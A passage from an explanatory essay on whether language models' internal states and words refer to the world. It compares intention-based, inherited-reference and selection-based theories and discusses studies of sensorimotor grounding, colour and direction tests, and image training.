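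*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) rejects this. It argues that words need a speaker's intentions to have a meaning, and that language models have no such intentions. Words with several possible referents support the first premise. "Paris" can be the capital of France or a town in Texas, and the speaker's intention determines which. Lucy's case doesn't count against this premise, because she can intend to refer to Peano without knowing what he was like.

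A defender of inherited reference could answer that something in a model also distinguishes Paris, Texas, from Paris, France, since the model continues texts about them differently. Researchers could look for the internal state responsible and swap it for the one produced by a text about the other town. If the swap changed every later statement to fit the other town, that state would do part of what an intention does. Whether it counted as an intention would still depend on what else an intention requires.

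Inherited reference may also be too easy to achieve. A program that prints random sentences from an encyclopedia produces strings with the right history, so its words refer in the same way as those in the printed book. Showing that a model's words refer therefore doesn't distinguish a model that tracks a city from one that copies sentences about it. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) similarly objects that the theory explains how a model's words connect with earlier human uses but gives an incomplete description. The theory also concerns the words a model writes, whereas our question was about a map in its activations.

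### What training selected a state to do

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that an internal state is about something only if it carries information about that thing and was selected because carrying that information helped the system.

Smoke carries information about fire without representing it, so carrying information is not enough to make something a representation. A representation can also be wrong, and selection explains how. Some neurons in the visual system respond to edges, and evolution preserved them because detecting edges was useful. If such a neuron fires when there is no edge, it has failed to do what it was selected for, so we can call its response a mistake.

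A language model meets the first condition indirectly. People write about things they have seen and done, and the order of their words can reflect the order of events, as in "I came, I saw, I conquered". Most people also get their information about enriched uranium from others, yet their thoughts are about uranium.

The second condition is harder to meet by predicting text. Training rewards a model for matching the text, so if a web page puts a lake in the wrong country, it rewards the model for predicting the wrong country. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore rely mainly on later training, in which people rank a model's answers partly by whether they are true. States that help produce true answers then persist because they carry correct information about the world. They claim only tentatively that prediction alone is sometimes enough, most plausibly in games. Othello-GPT's states, for example,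 track the board because this helps it predict legal moves. In the 2023 version of their paper, they also suggested that examples in a prompt can briefly set a standard of success that depends on the world.

So on their theory, a text-only chat assistant would refer to things in the world if its training included feedback on accuracy, but a model trained only to predict text mostly would not.

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* objects that states in a pretrained model represent co-occurrence statistics, and that the feedback used in fine-tuning redirects them towards human beliefs rather than facts about the world. Suppose the people ranking answers all think that Loch Ness is Britain's deepest lake, when Loch Morar is deeper. They would reward the model for saying "Loch Ness", and training would select whatever state produced that answer, even though it is false.

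The same puzzle arises for animals. A frog snaps at flies and at other small, dark, moving things, and philosophers disagree about which of these its visual system represents. For language models, the objection is weaker when no person judges the answer. If a program scores code by running it, the reward depends on what the code does, not on what anyone believes about it. Training then provides the information that Bender and Koller said Java code alone could not. This doesn't refute them, because the model is no longer learning from form alone.

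A reader of Coelho Mollo and Millière's post on the Brains Blog raises a different worry, that engineers also tune industrial controllers so that their internal states guide successful behaviour. If such tuning is enough for representation, a heating system represents the temperature of a room. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept this, since they don't claim that a system with such states understands anything. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks why reference matters if it isn't evidence of understanding. Reference at least lets us say that a state is wrong about a particular thing, which we can't say of a pattern that merely matches that thing.

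### What text conveys about the senses

A text-only model might refer to roses and still lack much of what people know about them. Pavlick (2023), in *Symbols and grounding in large language models*, argues that we should look for measurable differences between the concepts of systems with and without grounding. If we can't find any, we have little basis for claiming that grounding matters to those concepts.

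*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared model ratings of about 4,442 words with human ratings from two existing collections. For the Glasgow Norms, people rated words on qualities such as how exciting they are or how easy it is to picture what they name. An average of 33 people rated each word, according to *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023). For the Lancaster Norms, 3,500 people rated how strongly they experience a thing through each of six senses, including the sense of the body's internal state, and through actions with five parts of the body. For example, they might rate how strongly they experience a flower by smelling it.

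Xu and colleagues gave four models nearly the same instructions and ran each model four times. They tested whether a model agreed with individual people less than those people agreed with each other. The table shows the number of dimensions on which they found no evidence that the model agreed less.

| Kind of dimension | GPT-3.5 (text) | PaLM (text) | GPT-4 (text and images) | Gemini (text and images) |
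|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not sensory or motor (7) | 4 | 2 | 7 | 3 |
| Sensory (6) | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Motor (5) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The researchers also compared how words relate to each other. Pasta and roses both have a strong smell, for instance, but pasta should be closer to noodles when all the senses are considered together. The researchers calculated the distances between words for each model and each person, then checked whether the model and the person ranked those distances similarly. For OpenAI's models, the correlation was only about 0.02 lower on the senses than on the non-sensory dimensions, but about 0.21 lower on actions. For Google's models, it was more than 0.2 lower on both. The evidence of a gap is therefore more consistent for actions than for the senses.

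This fits Browning and LeCun's claim that text leaves out much of what a surfer knows. But a poor rating doesn't prove that the information is missing from the model. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* cites a later study in which fine-tuning on some of the human ratings substantially improved models' performance. Some of the original gap may therefore have come from how the models organised or used what they had learned. *The Grounding Gap* (2026), however, argues that models also anchor abstract concepts differently from people, so the differences extend beyond sights and smells. By contrast, *Human-like conceptual representations emerge from language prediction* (2025) reports that language prediction alone can produce concepts that capture people's judgments and closely match patterns of brain activity.

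Colour is a good test case because people born blind learn about it largely from others. Xu and colleagues cite studies in which people born with limited vision responded to colour concepts much as sighted people do. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe a similar test of GPT-3 by Patel and Pavlick. The model received some colour names with their RGB codes, which give the amounts of red, green and blue, and had to supply the codes for other names. Red is (255, 0, 0) and yellow is (255, 255, 0), so a model that has learned that orange lies between red and yellow can guess that orange's code lies between theirs. GPT-3 did well, but many web pages list colour names beside their codes, so it may have memorised some answers.

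Patel and Pavlick's test of directions is harder to explain that way. They drew small grids out of text characters and gave GPT-3 examples of which positions count as "left" or "north". GPT-3 could then apply the words to new grids, even when the researchers had rotated the whole grid world so that the usual meanings no longer held. The examples tied some of the words to positions, and the structure GPT-3 had learned from text helped with the rest. This suggests that once something else has fixed what a few words refer to, a model could use the relations between words to greatly narrow down what the others refer to.

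### What training on images changes

Xu and colleagues found that the models trained on images agreed more with people on vision-related dimensions. The improvement extended to touch and to how easily people can picture a thing, perhaps because learning how things look also helps a model learn how they feel. But GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in other ways too, and Gemini, which was also trained on images, failed to reach human agreement on any sensory dimension. To isolate the effect of images, researchers would have to train two otherwise identical models, one with images and one without.

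Models trained on text and models trained on images seem to develop partly similar structures. Coelho Mollo and Millière cite a comparison of 12 language models trained only on text with 14 models trained only on images. The researchers learned accurate linear mappings between the two groups' internal spaces, and larger models matched better. In another study, a linear mapping from an image model into a language model was often enough for the language model to write accurate captions. This comes close to the test that Bender and Koller proposed, in which a model has to find the jumping dogs in a picture without having learned from captions. However, researchers train such mappings on examples that connect images with text.

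Images can thus add information about the world, but Coelho Mollo and Millière deny that they automatically add reference. CLIP, an OpenAI model, learned to match photos with their captions. If someone had captioned a photo of a wolf "my dog", training would have rewarded CLIP for matching the two. Its success depended on which caption came with which photo, just as a language model's depends on which token came next. Coelho Mollo and Millière think a text-only model that gets feedback on its accuracy is a better candidate for reference than CLIP.

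They develop the point by imagining an implant that records everything a person sees, hears and does. A model trained to predict the next few seconds of millions of such recordings would have far more information about surfing than any language model. But like a language model, it would be predicting the next item in a sequence that people had produced, without acting on the world itself.

A robot body does not guarantee reference either. In SayCan, a language model breaks a request such as "bring me an apple" into steps for a robot, but the model's training doesn't depend on whether the robot succeeds. By contrast, Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that an agent in a virtual room refers to an object after learning to call it a "dax", because its training rewarded it for picking up the right one. For the same reason, they see newer robot models, which learn from images, movements and the results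 of those movements together, as more promising than SayCan.

Harnad thinks words must be grounded through the senses and action, so feedback on text would not satisfy him. In *Language writ large*, he suggests that constraints within language might explain some of the models' apparent coherence. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that sensory states are also representations, so even if words are connected to them, something must still make those states about the world.

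### Disagreements about facts and about "about"

*Agentic Large Language Models* reports that about half of the language-processing researchers in a 2022 survey agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. The split could reflect disagreement about what such models can learn or about what "understand" means.

Several of the disputes above are about facts, such as how much a model can learn about touch from text, and whether feedback makes a model's states follow the truth or the beliefs of the people who give it. Researchers could test the second by having people reward a known mistake, such as the one about Loch Ness, and then checking whether the model still used the correct depths when comparing the two lakes with others.

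Everyone could agree on the activations and outputs of the two models with identical weights, and on the history of their guidebooks, and still disagree about what the models refer to. Mandelkern and Linzen's theory would imply that they refer to different squares, while Piantadosi and Hill's would imply that their concepts have the same meanings. Someone who thinks that reference requires intentions, and that models have none, would say that neither refers to anything. No experiment on the models could decide between these views, because the views differ over which relation to call "about".

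The choice between these theories isn't arbitrary. Coelho Mollo and Millière think a good theory should separate content from mere correlation, explain how a representation can be wrong, and help predict what happens when researchers intervene. Matching structure alone can't explain how a representation can be wrong. If any relation counts, a map of four squares fits every city with four squares, so it can never be a wrong map of any of them. Inherited reference does better, because Lucy's false belief is still a belief about Peano. But it explains errors in what a model writes more easily than errors in its activations, which a theory based on selection explains better.
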